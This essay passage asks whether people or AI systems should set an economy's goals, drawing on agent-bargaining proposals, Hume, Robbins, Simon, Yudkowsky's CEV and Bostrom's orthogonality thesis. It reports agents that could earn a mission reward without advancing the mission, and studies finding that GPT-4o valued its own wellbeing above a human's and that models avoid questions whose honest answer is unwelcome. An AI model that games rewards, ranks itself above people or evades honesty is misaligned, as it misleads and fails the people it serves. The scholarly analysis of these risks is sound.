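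An agent can harm its principal by representing them well. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had AI agents shop for headphones on behalf of invented consumers, whose maximum prices ranged from $50 to $500. Some agents received only a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who travels often and wants reliable noise cancellation. A second AI system read the agents' conversations with the seller and estimated the most the consumer would pay. For agents given only a description, the estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the consumer's true maximum. When agents received a budget and an order to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only 21 cents for each extra dollar of the true maximum.

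Deleting the consumer's occupation, lifestyle and possessions from the transcripts made little difference, because the clues were in how the agent shopped. If the tennis court's operator could read Ana's agent this way, it could set a minimum price of $11. She would still get her hour, but she would pay $4 more for it because her agent had accurately revealed her preference.

### Equal budgets and shared missions

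*Virtual Agent Economies* describes two designs for giving human aims more control over such markets. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect agents to form an economic layer that trades faster than people can supervise. They call this layer a sandbox economy, and its "permeability" is how much it and the human economy outside affect each other. They expect a highly permeable one to emerge unless people deliberately design it otherwise, and a crash among trading agents could then spread to the human economy.

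Their first design borrows from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user's agent receives the same amount of virtual currency and bids for shared resources, such as computing power, datasets or priority in a queue. The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, meaning that no user would rather have another user's purchases and leftover currency than their own. Suppose Ana's agent spends 70 of its 100 credits on a dataset, and Ben's spends 90 on computing power. This outcome passes the test if Ana prefers the dataset and 30 credits to the computing power and 10 credits, and Ben prefers the reverse.

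Equal budgets remove only one source of unfairness. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources, and that the auction ignores anyone who has no agent or does not want one. One person could also pose as thousands to collect thousands of budgets, so they suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human. This requirement would make the market's dependence on people explicit, because its currency would enter through verified humans.

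The second design is a "mission economy", a term the economist Mariana Mazzucato has used for markets that governments steer towards a public goal. Agents would earn virtual currency for work on a problem such as plastic pollution or pandemics once software had verified their results. Tomašev and colleagues suspect agents may be easier to coordinate than people, whose motives are more complicated.

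Individual users don't ask their agents for a mission like this, so its purpose has to come from a collective decision. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people will have chosen the mission by consensus, through suitable social and democratic processes, and their market does not produce that consensus. They also report criticisms that mission-led policy can reduce a complex problem to a misleadingly simple objective, and that progress on one mission can set back another, for example if environmental rules hold back growth in poorer countries. Agents might also find ways to earn the reward without advancing the mission. If the market paid for every tonne of plastic handed in, an agent could profit by buying new plastic and handing that in.

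### Krier's bargaining at scale

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, applies the idea of representative agents to disputes that people now leave to governments. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal that suited both of them if transaction costs were low. These are the effort and expense of finding the other people affected, agreeing terms and enforcing them. They are usually high, and Krier thinks this is why societies adopt blunt rules. AI agents could reduce these costs to almost nothing.

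Everybody would have a personal advocate, an agent that represents them and learns their preferences through conversation, adjustable settings and experience. It might learn that its user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or would share a car if this added less than ten minutes to the journey. It would then negotiate with millions of other agents over matters too small for people to bother with.

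Krier's main example is a delivery truck. A family has a child with asthma, so its agent broadcasts a high price for driving a diesel vehicle down the street. The truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route, and either pays the family and its neighbours or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price to zero, or even pay to clear the way, because their users want her to get there.

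When a developer wants to put up an ugly building, some residents might demand absurd sums, so Krier suggests that homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that members do best by being honest, because exaggerating could prevent the deal and would not increase anyone's share. As in the second-price auction, this works only if a member's own figure cannot raise the price that member receives. A homeowner whose demand sets the common price would still be tempted to exaggerate that demand. Krier also proposes taxing owners on whatever value they claim, so that an exaggerated claim soon becomes expensive.

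Krier proposes that agents use payments for commercial matters such as delivery routes, and equal votes for community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. Yet his example of the ugly building settles a question of neighbourhood character by payment. Somebody has to make the normative decision about which disputes go to the market and which to a vote, because neither procedure can determine its own scope.

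Krier makes a similar concession about rights. Before agents can bargain over diesel fumes, they need to know whether residents have a right to clean air or drivers have a right to use the street. Suppose clean air is worth $3 to the residents, and the detour costs the truck's owner $2. If the residents have the right, the truck takes the detour to avoid a $3 fee. If the owner has the right, the residents can offer $2.50 for the truck to take the detour. The air is equally clean, but in the second case the residents have paid for it. If they could afford only $1, the truck would use the street.

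Krier accepts that wealth can change the outcome in this way. A poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash. He therefore calls the starting allocation of rights "a normative, collective choice", which agents can make explicit and easier to renegotiate but cannot remove. He would start with the rights existing law recognises and change them through democratic politics. On Justified Posteriors he gave the example of an 11 p.m. noise curfew. Before eleven, a neighbour who wanted quiet would pay the host of a party to stop, and after eleven the host would pay the neighbour to let it continue.

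Courts would also have to make the truck's owner pay the fee, and governments would have to forbid some acts, such as releasing an engineered pathogen, no matter how much anyone would pay. An advocate would serve its user only within the law and the terms of the company supplying it. Krier's proposal therefore needs individual preferences to determine much of what the economy does and collective decisions to set its rules. Better bargaining software cannot replace those collective decisions.

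### Acting for someone and acting oneself

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a 2024 Nobel laureate, objects in the Gulf Times that an agent acting for a person differs fundamentally from that person acting directly. Most people dislike bargaining ruthlessly, and they care about their reputations. A firm could train an agent never to compromise, and a supplier with no other customer would have to accept its price. Acemoglu argues that giving everybody such an agent would not help, because every dispute would become a game of chicken in which neither side backs down. Each firm's owners might want a good price without wanting their agents to negotiate that way.

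Anthropic's experiment offers limited evidence on this point. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chances of selling or, after adjusting for higher asking prices, on how much it earned. But these agents were trading colleagues' unwanted belongings, and nobody had trained them never to yield.

The agents' ability mattered more. In parallel runs of the market, a stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a weaker one sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Participants still rated the two models' deals as equally fair on average. A seller who had haggled in person might have sensed that the buyer would pay more, but these sellers saw only the finished deal.

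Acemoglu also argues that people discover things by deciding for themselves. While arranging her game, Ana might realise that she would rather take her sister for a walk. An agent working from her past bookings would book the court, and she might never realise that she preferred the walk. In such cases her preference is not fully formed before she chooses, so an agent cannot simply act on it for her in the market.

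The hosts of Justified Posteriors put an extreme version of this worry to Krier. In the video game *Helldivers 2*, citizens of a "Managed Democracy" fill in a questionnaire, and an algorithm calculates the best policy from their answers. Krier agreed that this would be very undesirable and said that agents should enhance people's agency, not automate it away. He would happily send an agent to follow council business that he would otherwise ignore. This approach works well for decisions people already neglect, but it does less to protect the choices they now make themselves and could gradually stop making.

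Acemoglu would rather AI advise people and leave the decision to them. Shahidi and colleagues seek a middle course in which agents learn when to act alone and when to consult their principals. Ana's agent could have asked her one question before the auction, learned that the hour was worth $12 to her, and saved the $5. But Krier's advocates would handle countless small transactions in the background, and an agent that asked about each one would take up the time and attention it was supposed to save.

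## The case that choosing ends remains a human task

Mises's entrepreneurs need customers because customers have the money, and Krier's advocates need users because they have nobody else to represent. An older argument, which would apply even if neither claim were true, is that reasoning can find the means to an end but cannot supply the end, so even a machine that reasons perfectly must get its aims from somewhere else. Philosophers developed this argument in the eighteenth century, and economists later used it to explain which questions economics could settle.

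### Reason and desire

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason alone can never move anyone to act. He was attacking the common belief that virtuous people let reason overrule their passions, by which he meant desires and emotions of every kind. Mathematical reasoning, he wrote, affects conduct only when somebody has a use for the answer, as when a merchant adds up an account to learn what will pay a debt. People use reasoning about cause and effect to learn how to get what they want or avoid what they dread. Both kinds of reasoning serve desires people already have. Someone who cares about neither a cause nor its effect has no motive to act on the connection between them.

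Hume then argued that reason cannot hold back a desire either, because only a contrary impulse can do that and reason cannot produce one. He called reason "the slave of the passions". In his view, a desire doesn't describe anything, so it cannot be false, and someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a finger scratched has made no error of reasoning.

He did allow that a desire can rest on a mistake. People may want a thing that doesn't exist, or choose means that won't work. His example is someone who wants a fruit for its taste until they learn that it tastes bad. A town may want a dam because residents expect it to stop the floods. If an AI model shows that the dam won't stop them, residents will probably no longer want it, although they dislike floods as much as before. An AI system that only corrected factual mistakes could therefore change much of what an economy produces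 without choosing any ends.

Some desires are also easy to mistake for reasoning. Hume thought that benevolence and kindness to children can move people so calmly that they credit reason with the result. People could make the same mistake about software. A system that recommends closing a hospital ward must give some weight to cost, travel time and deaths. The calculation does not produce those weights, even though the recommendation appears to come from calculation alone.

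Later in the same work, Hume also remarked that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. An AI system may establish that closing the ward would save $3 million a year and add six minutes to the average ambulance journey. Nobody can conclude from this that the hospital ought to close the ward without first deciding how much the six minutes matter.

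The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports "heated debate" over what Hume's main theses mean. Followers of Immanuel Kant reject Hume's account of reason altogether because they think reason itself requires certain ends, such as respect for other rational beings. If they are right, the case for leaving ends to humans is weaker, since a machine that reasoned well enough might work out the right ends for itself.

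### Economics and the choice of ends

In his 1932 *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins called economics "entirely neutral between ends". He imagined a community devoted to sensual pleasures until a preacher converts it to asceticism. The rent of vineyards falls, and the rent of quarries rises because the converts want stone for churches. An economist can explain the rents before and after the conversion with the same tools, but they give no grounds for preferring either way of life.

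The same holds for policy. An economist can call a war or a minimum wage uneconomical if it wastes resources in pursuing its goal, but not because the goal is bad. Robbins pictured a committee of Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. He doubted that they could agree on whether charging interest is moral, but thought they might well agree on what would happen if the state regulated interest rates, "with Lenin perhaps dissenting". A perfect forecasting machine would help them only with the question about effects.

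Robbins thought economics was valuable because it shows people what they give up by choosing one end, and which ends they cannot achieve together. He denied that buyers can express every end through prices. A household cannot buy safety from an epidemic if its neighbours ignore sanitation. Citizens may vote for a tariff that protects the food supply in wartime, even though it works against their choices as shoppers.

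Later critics doubt that anyone can separate ends from means so cleanly. Mongin (2018) argues that neither the neutrality of science nor Hume's point about "is" and "ought" supports a separation as strong as the one Robbins wanted. *Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) objects that analysing means without regard to ends is less neutral than it looks, because in practice it amounts to minimising cost.

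The second objection is important for automation. Suppose a city asks an AI planner for the cheapest way to deliver meals to elderly residents, and the planner replaces a driver's daily visit with a weekly drone delivery. If the residents valued the driver's company, the planner has sacrificed one of their ends while apparently choosing only the means. People could keep the formal right to set ends and still lose much of what they want through decisions everyone considered technical.

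Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics and helped to found AI research, applied the distinction to individual decisions. He held that a decision rests on factual premises, which evidence can test, and value premises, which it cannot. Advice that a firm should choose a certain plan, for instance, combines the factual claim that the plan will maximise profit with the ethical claim that maximising profit is good. *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024) quotes Simon as writing that reason must first receive "a set of should's" as well as facts about the world.

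One of Simon's examples is finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals and the right number of calories. A computer can solve this problem given the nutritional limits and the price and contents of each food. A person who also wants to enjoy their meals has set a different problem, and the cheapest adequate diet is probably no longer the answer.

### One forecast, two decisions

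The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have built a theory of human work on the difference between prediction and judgment. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they say that people exercise judgment when nobody can describe a decision's objective in a form a machine can use.

Suppose an AI system puts the chance that a factory's pump will fail this year at 10%. A precaution that would prevent the failure costs 1, counting in thousands of dollars. An owner who cares only about average results should follow this rule:

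*buy the precaution if probability of failure × loss from failure > cost of the precaution*

Suppose the chance of failure is 10%. If a failure would cost 5, the expected loss is 0.5, so the precaution is not worth buying. If a failure would cost 20, the expected loss is 2, and the precaution is worth buying. The forecast is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how bad a failure is judged to be.

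Part of the valuation is a matter of fact, such as the price of a new pump, but the owner also has to decide whose losses count. A failure might cost the owner 5 in repairs and cost people downstream another 15 by polluting their river. The owner will buy the precaution if they count those people's losses equally with their own, but not if they ignore them.

The forecast determines how much this difference between the owners matters:

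| Forecast risk | Expected loss if failure costs 5 | Expected loss if failure costs 20 | Who buys the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.2 | 0.8 | Neither owner |
| 10% | 0.5 | 2 | Only the owner who counts 20 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 6 | Both owners |

Better forecasting can even end the disagreement. If ten of 100 such pumps will fail, but the system can only give each a 10% chance of failing, the owner who values the loss at 5 protects none and the owner who values it at 20 protects all of them. If the system can identify the ten, both owners protect only those. A rough valuation is then enough, though they still need one, because an owner who valued the loss below 1 would protect no pumps.

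Agrawal and colleagues found that better prediction raises the returns to some types of judgment and lowers the returns to others. They also showed that people will delegate some decisions to machines even where human input would improve the outcome. For example, the owner of 1,000 pumps might let software apply the same loss figure to all of them, including the one beside a school, because checking each one would take too long.

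### Judgment as a skill

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) distinguish two types of judgment. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice that something is worth starting or improving. Payoff judgment is the ability to know which action suits a situation, as when a doctor chooses a treatment based on a diagnosis.

In the simplest version of their model, a designer works in rounds. In each round the designer spots a possible improvement with probability *γ* and gains *M* by making it. The process ends the first time no improvement comes to mind. Its expected value is:

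*V = γM / (1 − γ)*

If *M* is 10, a designer who spots an improvement half the time can expect to create 10 in total, and one who does so 80% of the time can expect to create 40. If new software raises *M* to 15, the totals become 15 and 60, a gain of 5 for the first designer and 20 for the second. In the model, better tools therefore make this kind of judgment more valuable.

In the model, full automation makes improvements harder to spot because somebody has to specify the machine's judgment before the task begins. If the machine spots them 72% of the time and a human designer 80%, the designer makes four improvements on average before running out of ideas, and the machine makes about 2.6. If later gains count as much as earlier ones, the machine has to gain about 56% more from each improvement to do as well, perhaps by working more cheaply. Better tools widen the gap in the model by making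 the designer more productive. Agrawal and colleagues point out that American banks employed more people after cash machines arrived, and that AT&T took nearly a century to fully automate call switching.

The human advantage here comes largely from the model's assumption that a machine's judgment can at best equal a person's. The description of judgment as fixed in advance also does not fit an AI agent that can change its approach halfway through a task. In *Genius on Demand*, another 2025 paper, Agrawal and colleagues accept that AI may completely displace routine workers if it becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses.

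Opportunity judgment and payoff judgment are both abilities, which a machine could acquire. Deciding that a clean river matters more than cheap pumping is different, because a person who decides the other way may have worse values but needn't be any less skilled. The model gives a reason to expect that people will remain useful in making decisions for some time, but not that they would still choose the ends once machines had better judgment in the model's sense.

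### Proposals that reserve the choice for people

Eric Drexler has designed a way of organising AI work in which people make the main choices. He starts from the claim, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that intelligence is a resource and need not take the form of a single agent with its own agenda. Competing AI models propose plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems, which point out problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems then carry out limited tasks with fixed authority and resources. People can revise the ends as well as the means after the results are assessed.

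A city short of water might use the design like this. The council gives several models a target and a budget, and they generate plans for a desalination plant, leak repairs or higher charges for heavy users. Other models estimate each plan's effect on household bills and the coast. The council chooses the repairs. A year later it learns that they save water but close roads for longer than residents will tolerate, so it either changes the method or accepts a lower target.

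Drexler argues that a system with a bounded task has no need to seek power, and that models with opposing roles would find it hard to collude. But his design leaves open who must fill each role. In an earlier essay, Drexler noted that highly capable models could in principle perform any or all of them, which would include the council's. People would have to reserve that role for themselves. They would also depend on the models for good options. If no model suggests buying water from nearby farmers, the council may never think of it.

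An economist writing in Time similarly divides work into goal-setting, execution and evaluation, and says that AI is becoming "astonishingly good" at execution. Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress, suggests that people could respond by moving up into management and might come to live on income from ownership instead of wages. Anyone could then run a company staffed by AI agents.

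Commenters on Crawford's essay at Roots of Progress doubted that this would give most people much to direct. One predicted that owners would tell an agent to make them some income, either steady or as large as possible, and leave the rest to it, as many savers do with a retirement account. Such owners would have no say in what the economy made. Another pointed out that people who start with little capital usually acquire more through skilled work. If that work lost its value, those who were rich when advanced AI arrived might stay rich indefinitely.

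Management is also mostly about means, such as scheduling and checking work, so AI could replace most managers even if people still choose the ends. The blogger jefftk, in *Management is the Near Future*, expects people to manage AI workers but admits that language models may soon do that very well too. People might then be most useful for physical tasks under an AI's close direction, like a driver following GPS instructions. In the scenario *Looking back from 2041*, machines take over most management and people stay involved only in high-level decisions. People could still set an economy's goals this way if those decisions include what each business is for.

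The economist Daniel Susskind proposes that automation has "moral limits" because people believe a human ought to perform certain tasks. This belief differs from a customer's taste for a human barista, because someone who insists on a human judge may think it wrong for a machine to pass sentence. With AI that can do only narrow tasks, a moral limit requires a person to take part in particular decisions, such as whether to fire a weapon. With more general AI, people would have the larger job of ensuring that the system's conduct matches human values.

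Susskind reports several grounds for such limits. Some philosophers think only humans are capable of moral judgment, and others think only humans can bear responsibility for a decision. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, sees a kind of solidarity when one rational being judges another. Susskind expects these limits to last only if their defenders care who decides regardless of the results, because anyone who gives results some weight must accept a machine judge once its sentences are sufficiently better than a human's. He suspects that even people who now give results no weight will find that position hard to maintain as the machines improve.

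### Knowing best and having the right to decide

People who want humans to choose ends often combine two arguments. The first, from knowledge, is that people know best what they value. At present they often do, and the man whose agent bought him a second identical snowboard could have prevented the purchase with one sentence. But people also misjudge their wants, as when someone in Hume's example wants a fruit he wrongly believes is delicious, and an AI system might come to predict better than a family which holiday they would enjoy. The argument would then support letting the AI choose. Even while people do know best, the argument shows only that somebody should ask them what they value, which a survey could do without letting them decide.

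The argument from authority is that people are entitled to decide what governs their lives, whether or not they are good at it. A surgeon may correctly predict that a patient would be glad to have had an operation. If the patient refuses, the surgeon has a reason to explain the benefits again, but no right to operate. Bau makes this kind of argument in claiming that skill at identifying goals does not give anyone the authority to set them.

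Suppose an AI system could predict the result of a town's referendum on a new reservoir almost perfectly. The town could cancel the vote and act on the forecast if the purpose of voting is just to find out what residents want, but not if residents have a right to decide. They haven't agreed to a reservoir just because a system predicted they would vote for it. Holding the referendum also lets them hear one another's reasons and change their minds during the campaign, and share responsibility for the result afterwards.

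Authority is harder to assign when a decision affects a whole economy. The patient decides about one body, but the reservoir will flood somebody's farm. A right to govern one's own life does not settle whether the farmer, the voters or the water company's shareholders should prevail. The shareholders' claim also rests on property, which not everyone has. People can also give their authority away. If a town lets an AI system choose its public works but can take that power back, it has only delegated it. If it cannot, today's residents have also given away their children's power to choose.

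### Why the source would have to be human

If Hume was right that reason alone cannot set ends, an economy's ends must come from somewhere else, but not necessarily from humans. Robbins wrote that economics assumes people have ends, by which he meant tendencies in their conduct that one can define and understand. A machine could have such tendencies. Simon's definition of rational behaviour depends on the actor's goals, and would apply equally to a machine with goals.

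One way to complete the argument is to add the premise that AI has no desires. A reader at Roots of Progress thought that AI systems could not be customers because they have had no desires "so far" and do nothing in their spare time. Drexler gives a more lasting reason. Animals evolved under pressure to survive, whereas developers train models to perform tasks, so a very capable system need not have long-term goals of its own. But he accepts that somebody could build one that does, so the premise would hold only as long as nobody did. An AI could also be a source of ends without feeling anything, by directing steel and energy according to a consistent ranking of outcomes.

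Hume offers another possible premise. He located morality in human feeling and compared vice and virtue to sounds and colours, which he thought exist in the perceiver's mind. On this view, human reactions are the only test of what is good by human standards. But an AI system could apply that test without giving people any control, just as a paint company can match a colour to its customers' eyesight without letting them run the company. A being with a different nature might also have different sentiments, and Hume's theory gives no obvious reason to call them mistaken.

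The premise that nobody can fully describe human values to a machine is well supported, so for now people have a part in many decisions. But a system that learns from conversations and past choices may not need a full description. The premise that only people can be responsible is strongest for decisions such as a prison sentence, where somebody ought to answer to the person affected. It is weaker in ordinary commerce, where the law can make owners pay for harm their software causes, whoever or whatever chose the goal.

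The premise that people have a right to decide is the strongest, because improvements in AI do not undermine it. It would need further defence if some AI systems came to have interests of their own, since they might then have rights too. It also supports only the conclusion that people ought to choose an economy's ends. To keep doing so in practice, they would have to control the economy's resources and be able to check that AI agents had carried out their intentions. They would also have to accept some results worse than a machine's choice would have produced.

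## The case that AI could choose ends without humans

People could have every right to set an economy's goals even if an AI system could set them without human help. Those who think AI could do this mean different things by it. A system might predict what people would choose and stop asking them, which would keep human wants as the standard. It might work out for itself what is valuable, and then it might overrule what people want. Or it might act on preferences of its own, and then it would satisfy human preferences only if the two happened to coincide.

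### Predicting the answer instead of asking

Every question an AI system asks people takes up their time, even when the answer is predictable. Suppose software makes 1,000 small purchases a month for a household. It guesses the household's choice correctly 95% of the time, and each wrong guess costs $1, so guessing costs $50 a month. If answering a question takes ten cents' worth of the household's time, asking about every purchase costs $100 a month. Asking is worthwhile only when the expected loss from guessing is larger than the cost of asking.

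Suppose software guesses which home a family would choose to rent, and a wrong guess might cost them $20,000. If the software is right 99% of the time, the expected loss is $200, so the family should probably spend an hour discussing the choice. At 99.99%, the expected loss is $2, which is less than an hour of their time is worth, so they might as well let the software decide. Guesses may never become that accurate. If they do, more and more decisions would pass to machines by the same reasoning, with no kind of decision exempt, though people would still get what they would have chosen.

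The same could happen to collective decisions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's preferences to match those of a synthetic citizens' assembly. The assembly's members were profiles drawn from US census data, so no actual citizen had to deliberate or vote. The adjustment reduced the model's political bias, including in scenarios outside its training.

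But even a perfect forecast of every person's wishes would not settle how to combine them. Suppose a town can afford one of three projects. Sixty residents rank a swimming pool first, a library second and a car park third. The other forty rank the library first, the car park second and the pool last. A majority vote picks the pool. A Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, picks the library by 140 points to 120. When developers train a model on many people's comparisons of its answers, those people don't vote on the rule for combining them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual method is equivalent to a Borda count.

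Neither rule takes account of how strongly residents feel. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, if everyone's preferences are consistent enough to express as numbers, a similarly consistent planner that respects unanimous preferences must rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

*U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ*

Here *Uᵢ* is how much person *i* values an outcome and *wᵢ* is that person's weight. If each of the sixty values the pool 1 unit more than the library, and each of the forty values the library 2 units more than the pool, equal weights favour the library by 80 to 60. But these units have no natural size. If we halve the scale for the forty, their total falls to 40 and the pool wins. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that comparing one person's gain with another's needs a moral justification, which utility theory cannot provide.

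One response is to stop combining people's wishes. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that current training serves a hypothetical "average user" who represents no real person particularly well. She wants models to learn individual preferences within shared safety limits. That would work for holidays, but the town can build only one project. An AI system could predict which voting rule residents would choose, but if they disagreed about that too, it would need another rule to settle the disagreement. Somebody eventually has to choose a rule. If a developer picks one for convenience, a human has still made the choice, though without consulting the residents.

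Even a correct prediction may not reveal what a person wants when her reasons don't settle the choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better, yet not think they are equally good. Software might correctly predict from her age and family ties that she will leave. But it would be odd to say the prediction had revealed what she wanted, since she comes to want one of these lives partly by choosing it. This objection has little force for minor purchases like toothpaste, where most people would gladly give up the choice.

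### Discovering what is right

A system that acts on its predictions of people's choices will reproduce their moral mistakes. If it had perfectly predicted the choices of American voters in 1800, it would have kept slavery. This is the best reason to want an AI system to work out what is valuable instead of relying on what people would choose.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Suppose a region has to decide how much groundwater to leave for people who will live there in 2200. Those people cannot buy water or vote today, so neither prices nor forecasts of votes represent them. A realist can say there is a right amount to leave and everyone now alive may be wrong about it. A better reasoner might get closer to the answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006) that a superintelligence,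 meaning an AI whose intellectual abilities far exceed any person's, could easily surpass humans in moral thinking to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers a design called "moral rightness", in which builders give an AI system the goal of doing what is morally right and rely on its superior abilities to find out what that is. They would not need to tell it what anybody wants, but they would have to define "right" in terms a machine can work with. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* points out that a designer has to supply "an actual computable question". One designer might define the right amount of groundwater to leave in the ground as the amount that minimises suffering, and another as the amount that an impartial and fully informed observer would approve. The two systems could then leave different amounts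 because their designers chose different definitions. If moral realism is false, there may be no right amount for either system to find.

People would also have difficulty checking the result. Suppose the system concludes that the region must close its breweries. If residents can follow the argument, it may persuade them to close the breweries themselves. If they can't, they have no way to distinguish a moral discovery from a malfunction. Patients can judge a surgeon by whether earlier patients recovered, but nobody has a list of correct moral answers against which to score the system's past conclusions.

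### Extrapolating what people would want

Moral rightness is one form of indirect normativity, which Pablo's forum entry *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The approach appeals to people who doubt their own values. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a powerful AI system and realise they might be wrong about some things. If they wrote their own values into the system, later generations would have to live with those values.

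The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known scheme of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends the idea to all of humanity. The AI system would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

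Yudkowsky says the system should be more cautious when it cannot predict what a person would come to want (spread), when the person's wishes contradict one another (muddle), or when the extrapolated wish would be hard to explain to the person as they are now (distance). It should weigh how strong a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky was still revising these rules as he wrote.

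In the groundwater case, farmers may want to pump as much as they can. Their extrapolated selves would know how slowly the water returns and have debated what they owe their descendants. If nearly all of them would then want to pump less, the system would limit pumping. If they still disagreed, it would leave the decision open. *Superintelligence* credits CEV with allowing for moral growth in this way.

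CEV uses far more human input than moral rightness. It may need a detailed model of every person's mind, and its programmers must choose the first version of the procedure. Yudkowsky admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He also considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he is reluctant to give people today a veto over the future, since Americans in 1800 would have found much of modern life horrifying. People would not vote on the system's decisions at first, though he expects direct votes to count for more as people become wiser.

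Yudkowsky thinks humanity would remain in charge of its destiny under this scheme. Human minds would be the source of the system's aims, but it is less clear that humans would decide, because a farmer's extrapolated wish could defeat the one he actually has. Yudkowsky thinks a helpful person should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and enjoy meddling, but that different precautions apply to machines. Better extrapolation would remove the first worry, but the farmer might still object that nobody had asked him.

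CEV also needs a way to tell whether a person has grown wiser or only changed. *coherent extrapolated dreaming*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, claims that CEV lacks a theory of what is capable of becoming wise. A thousand simulated years of debate might make Fred wise or turn him into a fanatic, and programmers who decide which changes count as improvements are already choosing ends. People may also still disagree after this reflection. In Yudkowsky's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the system follows extrapolated wishes only to the extent that most people's would agree. This caution suits a system meant to avoid disasters better than one meant to run an economy. Somebody must decide this year whether to pump the water, and if the system leaves the question open, it in effect lets the farmers pump.

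### Intelligence without good ends

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt that a very intelligent system would look for the right ends at all. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that almost any level of this skill could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

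Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire supports the thesis, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on it. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, a system might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might become highly intelligent without forming moral beliefs. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit calls this irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner. A highly intelligent mind might recognize that treating Tuesdays differently is arbitrary, but it would also have to care about that to change its preference.

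This weakens the hope that a clever enough machine would choose good ends, because the machine might understand morality perfectly and ignore it. It also weakens the belief that ends must come from people, since a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, such as that of the planner that overvalued films. Experiments are needed to find out whether real AI systems have goals or preferences of their own.

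### What language models choose

Mazeika and colleagues described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time, presenting each pair in both orders. One test of coherence is whether the choices form a cycle, as when a model picks a parrot over a kayak, a kayak over a bicycle, and a bicycle over a parrot. Random choices would form cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices did so in fewer than 1%.

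The researchers then gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ²*, which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model picks *x* over *y* is:

*P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))*

The function *Φ* converts the result into a probability. If *x*'s average utility is 1 unit higher than *y*'s and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time. The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility for them over 60% of the time.

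Some of the preferences were alarming. The utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries. It again valued lives unequally when a four-point scale forced it to favour one country, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when a five-point scale included a neutral option.

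Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Listing the answers in reverse, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. These results make it hard to treat the rankings of human lives as firm convictions, but they don't explain why large models so rarely prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A preference that appears only when a model is forced to choose could still matter, because an AI system with one ambulance to send cannot answer "no preference".

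Both studies asked models what they preferred but didn't make them act on their answers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. When the tasks came from different occupations, they tended to choose scientific and technical work over real estate.

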